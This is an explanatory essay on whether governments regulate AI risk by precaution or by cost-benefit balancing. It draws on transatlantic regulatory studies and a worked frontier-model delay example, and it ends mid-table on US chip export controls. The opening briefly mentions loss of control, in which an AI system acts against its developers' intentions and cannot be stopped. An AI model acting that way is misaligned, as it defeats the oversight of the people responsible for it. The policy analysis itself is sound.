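# When governments treat AI risk with precaution rather than cost-benefit balancing

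## Precaution and cost-benefit balancing, and how to tell them apart

Governments often have to decide how to regulate a new technology before they know how dangerous it is. Artificial intelligence makes this harder than usual because the harms people fear from it differ so much in kind. A chatbot may give a distressed teenager dangerous advice. A criminal may use AI to find flaws in a bank's software. Some researchers fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Evidence of harm from a chatbot's advice can come from hospitals and courts, while evidence for loss of control comes mostly from laboratory tests and argument.

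Officials have two long-standing ways of deciding whether to restrict an activity. Precaution means restricting it before anyone has established that it does harm, because the harm might be serious. Cost-benefit balancing means restricting it only if the expected gains from the restriction exceed its expected costs. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing $1 billion of damage counts as a gain of $10 million.

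Precaution and cost-benefit balancing often lead to the same decision; both would justify a cheap measure against a likely disaster. They lead to different decisions when the possible harm is very large and the evidence about its likelihood is very poor. In those cases, most governments use precaution for some hazards and balancing for others.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution entered law through environmental policy, first in West Germany in the 1970s and then in treaties. The best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. They agreed that where an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". This is weak precaution, because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but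 commits governments to little else. It covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective remedies, and it does not specify who must prove what.

Strong precaution allows no activity until its proponent has shown that it is safe. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 placed the burden of proof on the proponent and dropped the Rio Declaration's conditions about cost and the seriousness of harm. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, went further in 2002. He told the US Senate that officials should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", a standard that nobody could meet if it were taken literally.

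Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), EU officials may act once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern, even if it cannot determine the size of the risk. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, open to revision as the science improves, and informed by an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. This is a weak form of precaution with procedural requirements. The Commission also described a stronger tool, prior approval, under which a country treats certain products as "dangerous unless and until businesses do the scientific work necessary" to demonstrate their safety. It accepted this reversal of the burden of proof for some products but declined to make it a general rule.

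The uncertainty of the evidence and the strictness of the government's response are separate matters. The US legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that every regulatory tool has a matching version of the precautionary principle. A government can respond to an unproven risk with a ban, a safety margin, or a duty to inform people. A disclosure law that legislators pass before anyone gets hurt is therefore a mild form of precaution.

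### What American and European officials have to weigh

In the United States, presidents made cost-benefit balancing the default for federal agencies. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced that order with the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which every president since has kept. An agency must assess both costs and benefits, and may regulate only after making a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. "Justify" is a weaker standard than "exceed", and Clinton acknowledged in the same clause that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify. The 2025 text, the White House's *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, keeps that clause.

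The instructions for cost-benefit analysis are in Circular A-4, a handbook that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, first issued in 2003. In November 2023, under the Biden administration, OMB lowered the rate at which analysts discount future benefits, told agencies to look at who gains and who loses, and let them count the worldwide effects of climate change. These changes generally made the analysis more favourable to regulation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered OMB, in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one.

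The same order contains a rule that matters more in practice. For each new regulation an agency must identify ten to repeal, and for fiscal year 2025 the total added cost of new regulations, net of repeals and without counting benefits, had to be "significantly less than zero", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes "10-to-1" Deregulation Rule*. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the economists Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue that this effectively replaces the benefit test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. They also point to an October 2025 OMB memo that drops the analysis requirements for repealing rules an agency considers plainly unlawful. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines without putting a money value on the health benefits, breaking with some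 30 years of its own practice. Fraas and colleagues criticise the policy, but they acknowledge that earlier presidents of both parties also pushed through favourite rules on thin analysis.

Federal agencies must still formally balance costs against benefits, but much of the practice has shifted to counting costs. An agency that drafted a new AI safety rule today would have to offset its cost with repeals and savings, however much harm it prevented, unless the rule was exempt, as some security and export rules are.

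None of this binds Congress or the states. A president can instruct the executive branch but can't order a legislature to show that a bill's benefits justify its costs. Congress can also write precaution into a statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act when it told the EPA to set air standards with an "adequate margin of safety". This matters for AI because American AI legislation has come largely from the states.

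The EU does its analysis at a different stage. The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for a major legislative proposal, comparing several options, including leaving the law as it is. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers then amend the proposal and vote on it, and they can pass a law even if its measured costs exceed its measured benefits. The Commission also defines costs and benefits more broadly. In its 2000 communication, it said that the examination is more than an economic calculation and includes how well a measure works and whether the public accepts it, and that health comes before economic considerations. Large costs and small measurable benefits would give an American analyst grounds to stop a rule, but would give a European official only an argument against it.

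### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The government could order a 90-day delay for testing, which would cost $500 million in lost sales and usefulness. The feared harm is a cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage.

Under cost-benefit balancing, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of the attack by at least half a percentage point, since 0.5% of the $100 billion loss equals the delay's $500 million cost.

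Now suppose the government asks experts how much 90 days of testing would cut the probability, and their answers range from 0.01 to 5 percentage points.

| Cut in probability (percentage points) | Expected gain | Gain minus cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (lowest estimate) | $10 million | −$490 million |
| 0.22 (geometric mean of the extremes) | $224 million | −$276 million |
| 0.5 (break-even) | $500 million | 0 |
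| 2.5 (arithmetic mean of the extremes) | $2.5 billion | +$2 billion |
| 5 (highest estimate) | $5 billion | +$4.5 billion |

Cost-benefit balancing does not settle the decision here, even if an official takes the middle of the range, because there are two ways to calculate it. The official would delay release using the ordinary average but allow it using the geometric mean, which treats the estimates as multiples of one another and is a common way to combine guesses that differ by factors of hundreds. Officials could also disagree about the discount rate. If the attack would come ten years from now, the break-even cut rises to about 0.6 points at a discount rate of 2 percent a year and to nearly 1 point at 7 percent.

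A worst-case rule has no such trouble. It looks at the 5-point estimate and says delay.

The burden of proof can also decide the outcome when estimates vary this widely. Credible experts put the delay's effect both far below and far above half a point, so the government would fail if it had to show that the delay achieves at least that much, and the company would fail if it had to show that the delay achieves less.

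### Sunstein's objection, and two replies

The worst-case rule looks decisive in the example only because the example contains just one worst case. If the model would also help hospitals spot an epidemic early, or if a careless foreign competitor would fill the gap, then delaying the model has a worst case too, so the same rule forbids delay as well.

Sunstein made this objection to strong precaution in general. He argued that it gives no direction, not that it is too cautious. Since every option creates some risk, it ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". His most familiar case is the drug lag. A government that requires long testing before a medicine can be sold protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones, and some patients die waiting. Similarly, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal.

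Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they look at only some of the risks. They weigh losses from a new activity more heavily than the gains they forgo, focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and fix on hazards that come easily to mind. If he is right, an alarm event, meaning a vivid incident or demonstration that makes a risk salient to the public or to officials, can determine which worst case gets attention.

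One reply is to defend only weak precaution, which Sunstein accepts. He calls the weak versions sensible, even truisms, and useful against lobbyists who demand certainty before any rule. But weak precaution in the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so the official in the worked example would still have to estimate costs and effects.

The other reply keeps some of precaution's force by limiting it to catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or of damage on a scale that cannot be undone. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply this to human extinction from AI. They argue that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero, and that the potential harm is so large that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction. They also claim that states already have a legal duty to act, on the basis that the precautionary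 principle is a general principle of international law. That claim is contestable, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.

The lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic of the catastrophic version but doubt that it offers much guidance on AI. They argue that if democracies restrict development, authoritarian states will probably carry on, so the overall danger may not fall. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is Sunstein's objection on a larger scale, since catastrophe is possible whether or not governments restrict AI.

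A 90-day delay can be reversed, unlike extinction. Economists have shown that when a harm is irreversible and knowledge is improving, keeping the choice open has value, which a cost-benefit calculation should include alongside the direct costs. This supports a delay if the time will be used to learn something, but it gives much less support to a permanent ban and none to a pause in which nobody runs tests.

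### When balancing itself says stop

Signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions on noisy evidence, shows that precaution and balancing are less opposed than they look. A regulator can make two mistakes: restrict a harmless technology, or permit a harmful one. Tests give the technology a score. Harmful technologies score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the regulator has to pick a cut-off and restrict whatever scores above it. The cut-off with the lowest expected cost depends on one ratio:

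R = (probability that it is harmless × cost of a needless restriction) ÷ (probability that it is harmful × cost of a missed danger)

Each cost here is how much more a mistake costs than the right decision. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful technologies follow bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. The best cut-off, measured in standard deviations from the harmless average, is then d/2 + ln(R)/d.

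When R equals 1, the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. If a missed danger would be far worse than a needless restriction, R is small and the cut-off is so low that practically any score leads to restriction. This is "stop", and it amounts to weak precaution because the regulator should not wait for more evidence from such tests when no likely result would change the decision. When R is large, practically any score leads to permission, which is "go". For values of R in between, the decision depends on the evidence, which is "wait and monitor".

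The quality of the tests matters as much as the stakes. When R = 1/100 and the tests are poor (d = 1), the cut-off lies 4.1 standard deviations below the harmless average. A harmless technology would pass only about once in 50,000 tries, so the decision is to stop. With good tests (d = 3) and the same stakes, the cut-off falls almost on the harmless average, and about half of harmless technologies pass, along with about one in 800 harmful ones. Better methods for evaluating AI models could therefore move a risk from stop to wait and monitor, even if no one's view of how bad the harm would be changed.

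The ratio also has to be calculated separately for each measure. A short delay costs little if it proves needless, so it may qualify for "stop" where a ban does not, if it prevents enough of the harm. Even when a measure qualifies, a regulator should adopt it only after showing that it has a net benefit.

This works only if the costs are finite. A person who counts human extinction as infinitely bad gets an R of zero and always chooses to stop, and one who treats the freedom to innovate as infinitely valuable always chooses to go ahead. If the public trusts no tests, d is zero and even a slight tilt in R pushes each camp to its own extreme, as happens in some AI debates. Somebody also has to list the possible harms, which is feasible for a tool that reads X-rays. It is not clear that anyone can do this for a frontier model, which has open-ended uses and misuses.

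### A middle position

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality, a policy of avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while governments build the capacity to regulate well later. That capacity includes expert staff, flexible legal powers, and access to information about what companies are developing. The policy is radical because it calls for governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. Winter and Bullock argue that the cost to taxpayers is small compared with the stakes of a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that the burden on companies would be negligible. Bullock (2026) places the policy between precaution and "permissionless innovation", the libertarian view that governments should enforce existing laws and otherwise leave AI to the market.

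Winter and Bullock support their case against early rules with two historical examples. American officials mostly left the young internet alone, which looks wise in hindsight. Congress tried to anticipate home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer soon made the act mostly obsolete. Two examples do not prove much, and a policy of learning from mistakes is poorly suited to a risk that arrives once and cannot be undone. Winter and Bullock allow for this in part, since they accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but they cannot guarantee that officials will recognise this in time.

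### Four questions for any rule

Politicians rarely announce which approach they are taking, and a law with "risk-based" in its preamble may take either one. Four coding questions make it possible to compare rules as different as a chip export control and a chatbot law.

1. How early did the rule come, relative to the evidence of harm? A rule that follows a laboratory demonstration but precedes any victim counts as early. One that follows a run of documented injuries does not.
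2. How stringent is it? The scale below runs from the loosest step to the tightest.
3. Who bears the burden of proof: the developer, to show that the activity is safe, or the government, to show that it is dangerous?
4. Was there a benefit test, meaning a required comparison of the rule's costs and benefits that could have stopped it? An analysis that officials commission after the decision does not count. Nor does a cap on costs alone.

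| Step | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Voluntary promise | Nothing enforceable |
| Disclosure | Publish or report specified information, such as a safety plan |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and answer for it in court or to a regulator if it does not |
| Prior approval | Wait for official permission before acting |
| Ban | Refrain altogether |

A rule is precautionary if it is adopted early and without a test of whether its benefits justify its costs. It is strongly precautionary if the developer must also prove safety. A rule that had to pass a benefit test is an example of balancing. Strictness alone doesn't show which approach a government took, because a ban can follow years of careful cost estimates and legislators can pass a disclosure law with little evidence. Some rules will be mixed, such as a late rule that nobody tested against its costs,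 and it is better to record them as mixed than to force them into one category.

Government inaction and voluntary company promises are a third outcome, separate from precaution and cost-benefit balancing. A company that promises to test its models can stop when it likes, and a government that accepts the promise has restricted nobody and may not have compared costs with benefits. The one exception is an agency that drafts a rule, finds that the costs exceed the benefits and drops it, because that agency has done cost-benefit balancing. Without such a comparison, inaction is weak evidence of what officials believed, since they may have judged the risk small, lacked the votes to act or never examined it.

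## What studies of other hazards found

Studies of hazards from tobacco to nuclear power have found that both Europe and the United States take precautions against some risks and not others. This contradicts the common belief that Europe regulates on suspicion while the United States waits for proof. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, expressed that belief in 1999 when he said that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved it risky, whereas Europeans refuse it if there is a chance of risk. The findings give no reason to expect the EU to take precautions against every AI risk and the United States against none.

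### One hundred risks drawn at random

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compared American and European regulation using a random sample of risks. Such comparisons usually generalise from a famous dispute, such as the one over genetically modified food. The researchers gathered every study they could find since 1970 that listed or ranked risks, which gave them 403 lists with nearly 12,000 entries. They removed entries about other parts of the world and a few that no government could regulate, merged the duplicates, and picked 100 at random from the remaining 2,878 distinct risks.

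For each of the 100 risks, the researchers looked up American and Western European law for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They counted an American state's law if it was earlier or stricter than the federal one, and in Europe they looked for the strictest national rules as well as EU ones. Two of them scored all 100 risks separately and then resolved their disagreements. They also gave each score a confidence weight, so that scores based on thin records counted for less.

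This method measures who acted first as well as who acted more strictly. Suppose the United States restricted a chemical in 1980 and Europe adopted an equally strict rule in 1990. The United States would have had the stricter rules for ten of the 35 years, so the chemical's average score would be −10/35, or about −0.29.

Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Either difference from zero could be due to chance. The individual risks changed in very different ways over time.

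| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
| --- | --- |
| Equally strict throughout | 21 |
| No information on either side's rules, scored as equal | 12 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

European rules became slightly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but by 2004 Europe's lead was less than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. The change was equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, with the rest unchanged. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book from the same research project, considered this sample alongside a dozen case studies. It again found that the two sides had been about equally strict overall since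 1970, with each stricter on particular risks.

Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge limits in their method. They compared what the law required without checking whether anyone enforced it, so a government could score well with strict rules that it ignored. They gave every risk the same weight, however many people it killed, and a slightly stricter rule earned the same point as a far stricter one. Because they scored doubtful cases as ties, the method leaned towards finding no difference. The two scorers' averages were about 0.10 apart, more than the 0.06 shift towards Europe in the weighted scores between the first five years and the last five. Both scorers still found a drift in the same direction.

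The study's most important limit for AI is that the researchers did not try to establish when evidence about each risk first emerged. They could tell which government acted first but not whether either acted early, which is the first of the four coding questions. A government that regulated a dust 50 years after the first deaths would still count as more precautionary than one that took 60. A score of zero can also mean that both governments were lax. The study is good evidence against a general European or American style, but it does not show how often either government acts before harm is established.

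### Beef hormones and donated blood

*Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) examines two uncertain risks from beef. Much the same agencies dealt with both, but the United States was more precautionary about one and Europe about the other.

Europeans began to worry about growth hormones in cattle in the 1970s, when people suspected that one hormone, used illegally in veal, had caused hormonal irregularities in adolescents. European ministers passed a first ban in 1981 and sponsored a scientific inquiry into five other hormones. The inquiry found that three posed no health risk and that there were no data on the other two. Later studies found no significant risk from those two either. In 1985 the ministers banned all five anyway. Frans Andriessen, the agriculture commissioner, said, "Scientific advice is important, but it is not decisive." The US Food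 and Drug Administration allowed all five. The remaining scientific question was about dose. The hormones cause cancer in laboratory animals at high doses, but the amounts in meat are tiny and people produce some of the same hormones naturally. The World Trade Organization ruled against the European ban in 1997 and again on appeal in 1998, but the EU was still defending it in 2002.

The roles reversed with mad cow disease. The disease had spread through British cattle since the mid-1980s, and in 1996 the British government reported that people might be catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The United States had no cases in cattle or people, but in August 1999 the FDA told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, in case blood could carry the disease. In 2001 it proposed cutting the limit to three months and excluding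 anyone who had spent five years elsewhere in Europe. The FDA called its 1999 policy a "Precautionary Measure" and acknowledged that nobody had documented transmission through human blood.

European officials thought the risk was theoretical. Britain began filtering white cells out of donated blood but could not realistically reject donors for having lived in Britain. France announced in February 2000 that it would not exclude travellers, because it was short of blood. It later barred people who had spent a year in Britain (Wiener 2003, *Whose Precaution After All?*), but this rule was still looser than the American one.

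The American rule risked causing blood shortages. The Red Cross expected the 1999 policy to remove about 2 percent of eligible donors, and estimates of the loss from the 2001 proposal ran from 5 to 8 percent of the blood supply. New York also stood to lose the quarter of its blood that it imported from Europe. Patients who need blood in an emergency can die for lack of it, so the FDA was accepting a fairly certain danger to reduce a speculative one. Wiener and Rogers found little evidence that any of the governments, American or European, had carefully weighed the two dangers.

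Wiener and Rogers considered five kinds of explanation for these cases: reasoned judgement of each risk, political systems, public perceptions, trade protection and legal systems. Each explained only part of the pattern. Trade protection could help explain the hormone ban, which suited European farmers, but nobody in the American beef trade gained from turning away blood donors. Memories of HIV in donated blood might account for the FDA's caution, yet France had the worst HIV blood scandal and was slower to restrict donors. Wiener and Rogers concluded that the context of the particular risk mattered more than national differences, though they allowed that the pattern might be random.

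### Did Europe become stricter after 1990?

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that the United States was usually the stricter regulator until about 1990 and that Europe has usually been stricter since. His evidence comes from case studies of food and agriculture, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products.

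Vogel gives three causes. The first is public opinion. After a series of scandals, Europeans grew distrustful of official reassurance, and mad cow disease made them suspicious of genetically modified food, although the two are scientifically unrelated. Vogel's earlier workshop paper, *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, traced the transatlantic split over such food to recent changes in European politics. The second cause is the preferences of political leaders. Republicans in Washington worked to hold back environmental rules while Green parties entered European parliaments and governments. The third is the criteria that officials use to judge policies. European governments wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, while American agencies relied on cost-benefit analysis.

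Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues defended *The Reality of Precaution* in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, their contribution to a 2013 symposium in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* on that book and Vogel's. They agree with Vogel about most of the individual cases, including hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals, but say that his cases cannot support a general claim because he did not choose them at random. Only five of the 100 risks in their own sample showed a full reversal from stricter American to stricter European rules.

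According to his opponents, Vogel replied that he had studied only important health and safety risks caused by businesses. That excludes terrorism and, in his view, mad cow disease in blood. Wiener and colleagues call this limit arbitrary because farms, feed companies and blood banks all played a part in the blood case. They also made a preliminary attempt to apply it to their sample. About 80 of the 100 risks came from business, including all five reversals, so the share of reversals rose only from 5 to 6 percent.

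There is a strong objection to Vogel's third cause. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan introduced cost-benefit review of American rules years before 1990, and the EU adopted its own impact assessments from 2001. If such reviews restrain precaution, they should have done so in the United States before 1990 and in the EU after 2001, which is the opposite of the pattern Vogel describes.

Wiener and colleagues' reply about importance is weaker. Vogel and one of the reviewers, Adam Burgess, suspected that the shift towards Europe would look larger if important risks counted for more. Wiener and colleagues consider this highly implausible because the 5 or 6 percent of risks that moved towards Europe would have to matter many times more than all the rest. But that percentage is a net figure, based on 21 risks that moved towards European strictness and 14 towards American strictness. A weighted average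 could therefore show a clear shift if the 21 included the more important ones. Wiener and colleagues do point out that two of the biggest killers, tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, moved towards American strictness. Neither side presented a weighted average in the symposium.

The two camps partly answer different questions. A random sample is the better guide to how governments treat risks in general. But Vogel studied prominent risks that come from business decisions, and AI is one of these. His account of how scandals and party politics shape the response to such risks could be right even if Europe did not become stricter about risks in general.

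### Precaution against terrorism

The clearest American example of strong precaution in these studies is the 2003 Iraq war. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener argue that the Bush administration adopted the precautionary principle after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without using the name.

Part of their evidence is the administration's own reasoning. President George W. Bush said in 2002 that "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." In the same year Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, defended precaution by saying that a person who smells smoke does not wait for the house to burn down. The administration also reversed the burden of proof. During the 1990s the United States and the United Nations needed evidence that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction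 to justify further action. By late 2002 the White House said that Saddam Hussein had to show that he had none. Strong precaution similarly requires a chemical company to show that its product poses no hazard, and in both cases it is very hard to prove that something does not exist. Meanwhile, the administration's chief regulatory official compared the precautionary principle in health and environmental policy to a unicorn.

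Iraq turned out not to have the suspected weapons of mass destruction. By mid-2005 an independent count put Iraqi civilian deaths at about 24,000, and an earlier household survey in *The Lancet* had suggested 100,000 or more. Stern and Wiener object that nobody had to compare the expected gains with the costs and side effects beforehand, though they do not conclude that precaution against terrorism is always wrong. The White House reviews the cost-benefit analysis behind a major health rule and can send the rule back. Stern and Wiener found no comparable review for counterterrorism and proposed creating one.

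They give three reasons for the change of strategy. Deterrence does not work well against suicide attackers. Intelligence agencies missed the September 11 plot and then overstated the next threat, which the official British inquiry under Lord Butler called a well-known effect of remembering past failures. The attacks also left the public and its leaders with an intense dread of another. They also point out that the political right tends to favour precaution on security and oppose it on the environment, while the left does the reverse.

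The French economist Olivier Godard objected to the comparison because careful versions of the principle, such as the European Commission's, require risk analysis and proportionate measures, which the Iraq war lacked. Stern and Wiener accept this and say that the war matches the more aggressive versions. Other critics doubt that weapons were the real motive. The case also does not prove a lasting American habit. The random sample of 100 risks included three on war, security and terrorism, and on average Europe had stricter rules for them between 1970 and 2004. Three risks are too few to establish a European habit either, but the result suggests that the American response depended heavily on the circumstances of the time.

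### Nine British risks

Governments are also inconsistent within a single country. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, compared nine ways of handling risk in Britain, including those for dangerous dogs, released sex offenders, local roads, and pesticides in food and in water. The book counted radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and causes lung cancer, as two cases, because employers had legal duties to protect their workers from it while householders mostly received advice. Parliament, by contrast, banned certain breeds of dog in 1991 within months of heavy press coverage of attacks, although dogs kill far fewer people than radon does.

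Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin tested whether government steps in where markets and lawsuits fail, follows public opinion, or follows organised interests. None of these explanations accounted for all nine cases. Since all nine came from one country, national culture cannot explain the differences between them. In the radon comparison the hazard was also the same, since the gas is equally dangerous in both places, and the cases differed in who had to act and which law applied.

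### Why vivid examples attract precaution

Sunstein's explanation for this selectivity starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2005) describes how sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, although the danger does not rise and fall in the same way. In one experiment, psychologists told students about an invented illness, supposedly spreading on campus, and asked them to imagine having it. Students who read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle pain thought they were more likely to catch it than students who read about an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system.

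Social pressure can amplify the effect. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people take one another's alarm as evidence, repeat it, and become reluctant to voice doubts. Each repetition makes the example easier to recall. Politicians then face demands for action that may have little to do with the size of the risk. In the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, concern about herpes and teenage suicide rose in this way, far out of proportion to any change in the number of cases.

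A vivid example can also determine which of two opposite precautions a government takes. Wiener notes that American regulators set tight limits on soot from diesel engines to protect people's lungs, while European governments encouraged diesel because it emits less carbon dioxide. Both were guarding against uncertain harm, but the American policy worsened climate change and the European policy worsened soot pollution.

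Sunstein presents his account of national differences as a hypothesis because researchers lack good comparative data on what people in different countries fear. He admits that European action on climate change is puzzling, since there were few vivid incidents that people could confidently blame on it. He suggests that people also weighed costs and benefits in a rough, intuitive way, with Americans thinking that cutting emissions would cost them a great deal and Europeans thinking it was worth the cost. The availability account also has difficulty explaining mad cow disease, since British officials could see the sick cattle and still acted slowly. An alarm event makes strict rules more likely, but on this evidence it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

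### Six candidate explanations, and what each predicts for AI

These studies suggest six reasons why a government might take precautions against one AI risk and not another. Some of these reasons can operate together, as the terrorism case shows, so the useful cases for telling them apart are those in which some favor precaution and others don't.

If alarming events drive precaution, legislators will act within months of a vivid case, such as a death that newspapers connect to a chatbot. They will neglect harms that appear only in statistics, such as a hiring program that rejects slightly more women than men. Loss of control over AI would attract strict rules only after a frightening incident or an equally frightening demonstration. Rules adopted without any such event would count against this explanation, as would alarming events that led to no new rules.

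If security framing, meaning the presentation of a risk as a threat from an adversary, explains precaution, officials would restrict an AI capability earlier, on thinner evidence and without a benefit test when they describe it as a weapon in foreign hands. They would hesitate to restrict the same capability when they describe it as a consumer hazard. September 11 was both an alarm event and a security threat, so it cannot separate the two explanations, but a strict security rule adopted without a recent incident would.

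The third explanation is that the politics of a rule depend on whether its costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many, as the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). People mostly organise only when they have a lot at stake.

| | Benefits to a few | Benefits to many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Costs to a few** | Organised groups fight each other, and the result is usually a compromise | Those who pay resist, and usually win unless an advocate or a scandal rouses the public |
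| **Costs to many** | The beneficiaries lobby, and the rule passes quietly | The rule passes if it is popular |

Most AI safety rules belong in the top right of the table, because a few wealthy developers would pay for them and everybody would be slightly safer. Wilson's scheme predicts that such rules will fail or be scaled back unless somebody can mobilise the public. Rules with organised beneficiaries, such as parents' groups or a licensed profession that fears competition, should do better. Companies can also support regulation. Wiener and Rogers mention cases in which firms may have sought rules that would cost their rivals more than themselves.

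Officials may simply have preferences of their own, as Vogel's second cause implies. If so, policy will change when a new government takes office, even if the evidence about AI does not. Stern and Wiener's remark about left and right suggests that in the United States, Republicans would favour precaution against AI in the hands of foreign rivals, and Democrats would favour it against harm to consumers, workers and minorities. Blame also matters. French courts convicted officials over HIV in the blood supply, and intelligence analysts remembered September 11. Officials who were recently blamed for missing a danger will probably be strictest about the next similar one.

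Which law covers a risk may also affect how strictly it is regulated, so two AI systems that pose the same danger could face different rules. American agencies normally have to meet a benefit test, but state legislatures don't have to. Medicines law requires makers to prove safety, so the maker of an AI system covered by it would bear the burden of proof, while the maker of a chatbot that gives similar advice may not. The chance to sue afterwards can also reduce the pressure for rules in advance. Wiener and Rogers suggest this as one reason the United States has been reluctant to adopt the precautionary principle, and they note that blood banks, which the FDA regulated strictly, were immune from most such lawsuits in almost every state.

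Finally, governments may be responding sensibly to the merits of each risk. There are good reasons for precaution when a harm would be enormous, slow to appear or impossible to undo, and good reasons against it when restriction is costly or creates dangers of its own. The EU's treatment of a hormone that raises milk yields partly fits this explanation. In 1990 it banned the hormone temporarily so that scientists could study it, and in 1999 it made the ban permanent after research showed that the injections harmed cows. If the explanation holds for AI, the earliest and strictest rules should cover catastrophic risk, with lighter rules for harms that a court can put right afterwards, and rules should change when the evidence does. Wiener and Rogers found few signs that American or European officials had weighed these reasons for each risk, so a strict rule against a grave danger is weak support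 for this explanation unless officials weighed the alternatives first or revised the rule when they learned more.

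## Chip export controls against China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China chips used to train AI, and told exporters to expect a refusal. No attack or disaster preceded the rule, so the case helps to separate two explanations for precaution, alarm events and security framing. The closest thing to an alarm event was China's test of a hypersonic missile in the summer of 2021, which General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, called "very close" to a Sputnik moment. But the test drew attention to Chinese missiles rather than AI, and the rule came more than a year later.

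### What the October 2022 rule restricted

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, required exporters to get a licence before sending China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them. Exporters also needed a licence to supply parts for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within a fixed volume. The bureau also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not simply make its own, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips.

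The rule also covered foreign products, so a chip made in Taiwan needed an American licence if its makers had used certain American software or technology. Without this provision the controls would have had little effect, since Taiwanese factories produce most of the world's advanced AI chips.

The bureau identifies the chips by their performance. In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Multiplying by length makes the score hard to manipulate, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

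Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips, and its A100 met both conditions. The company slowed the chip's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about connections and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area, which stopped buyers from combining many small, dense chips. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials described the changes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

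| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | No licence needed until late 2023, because of its slower connections |
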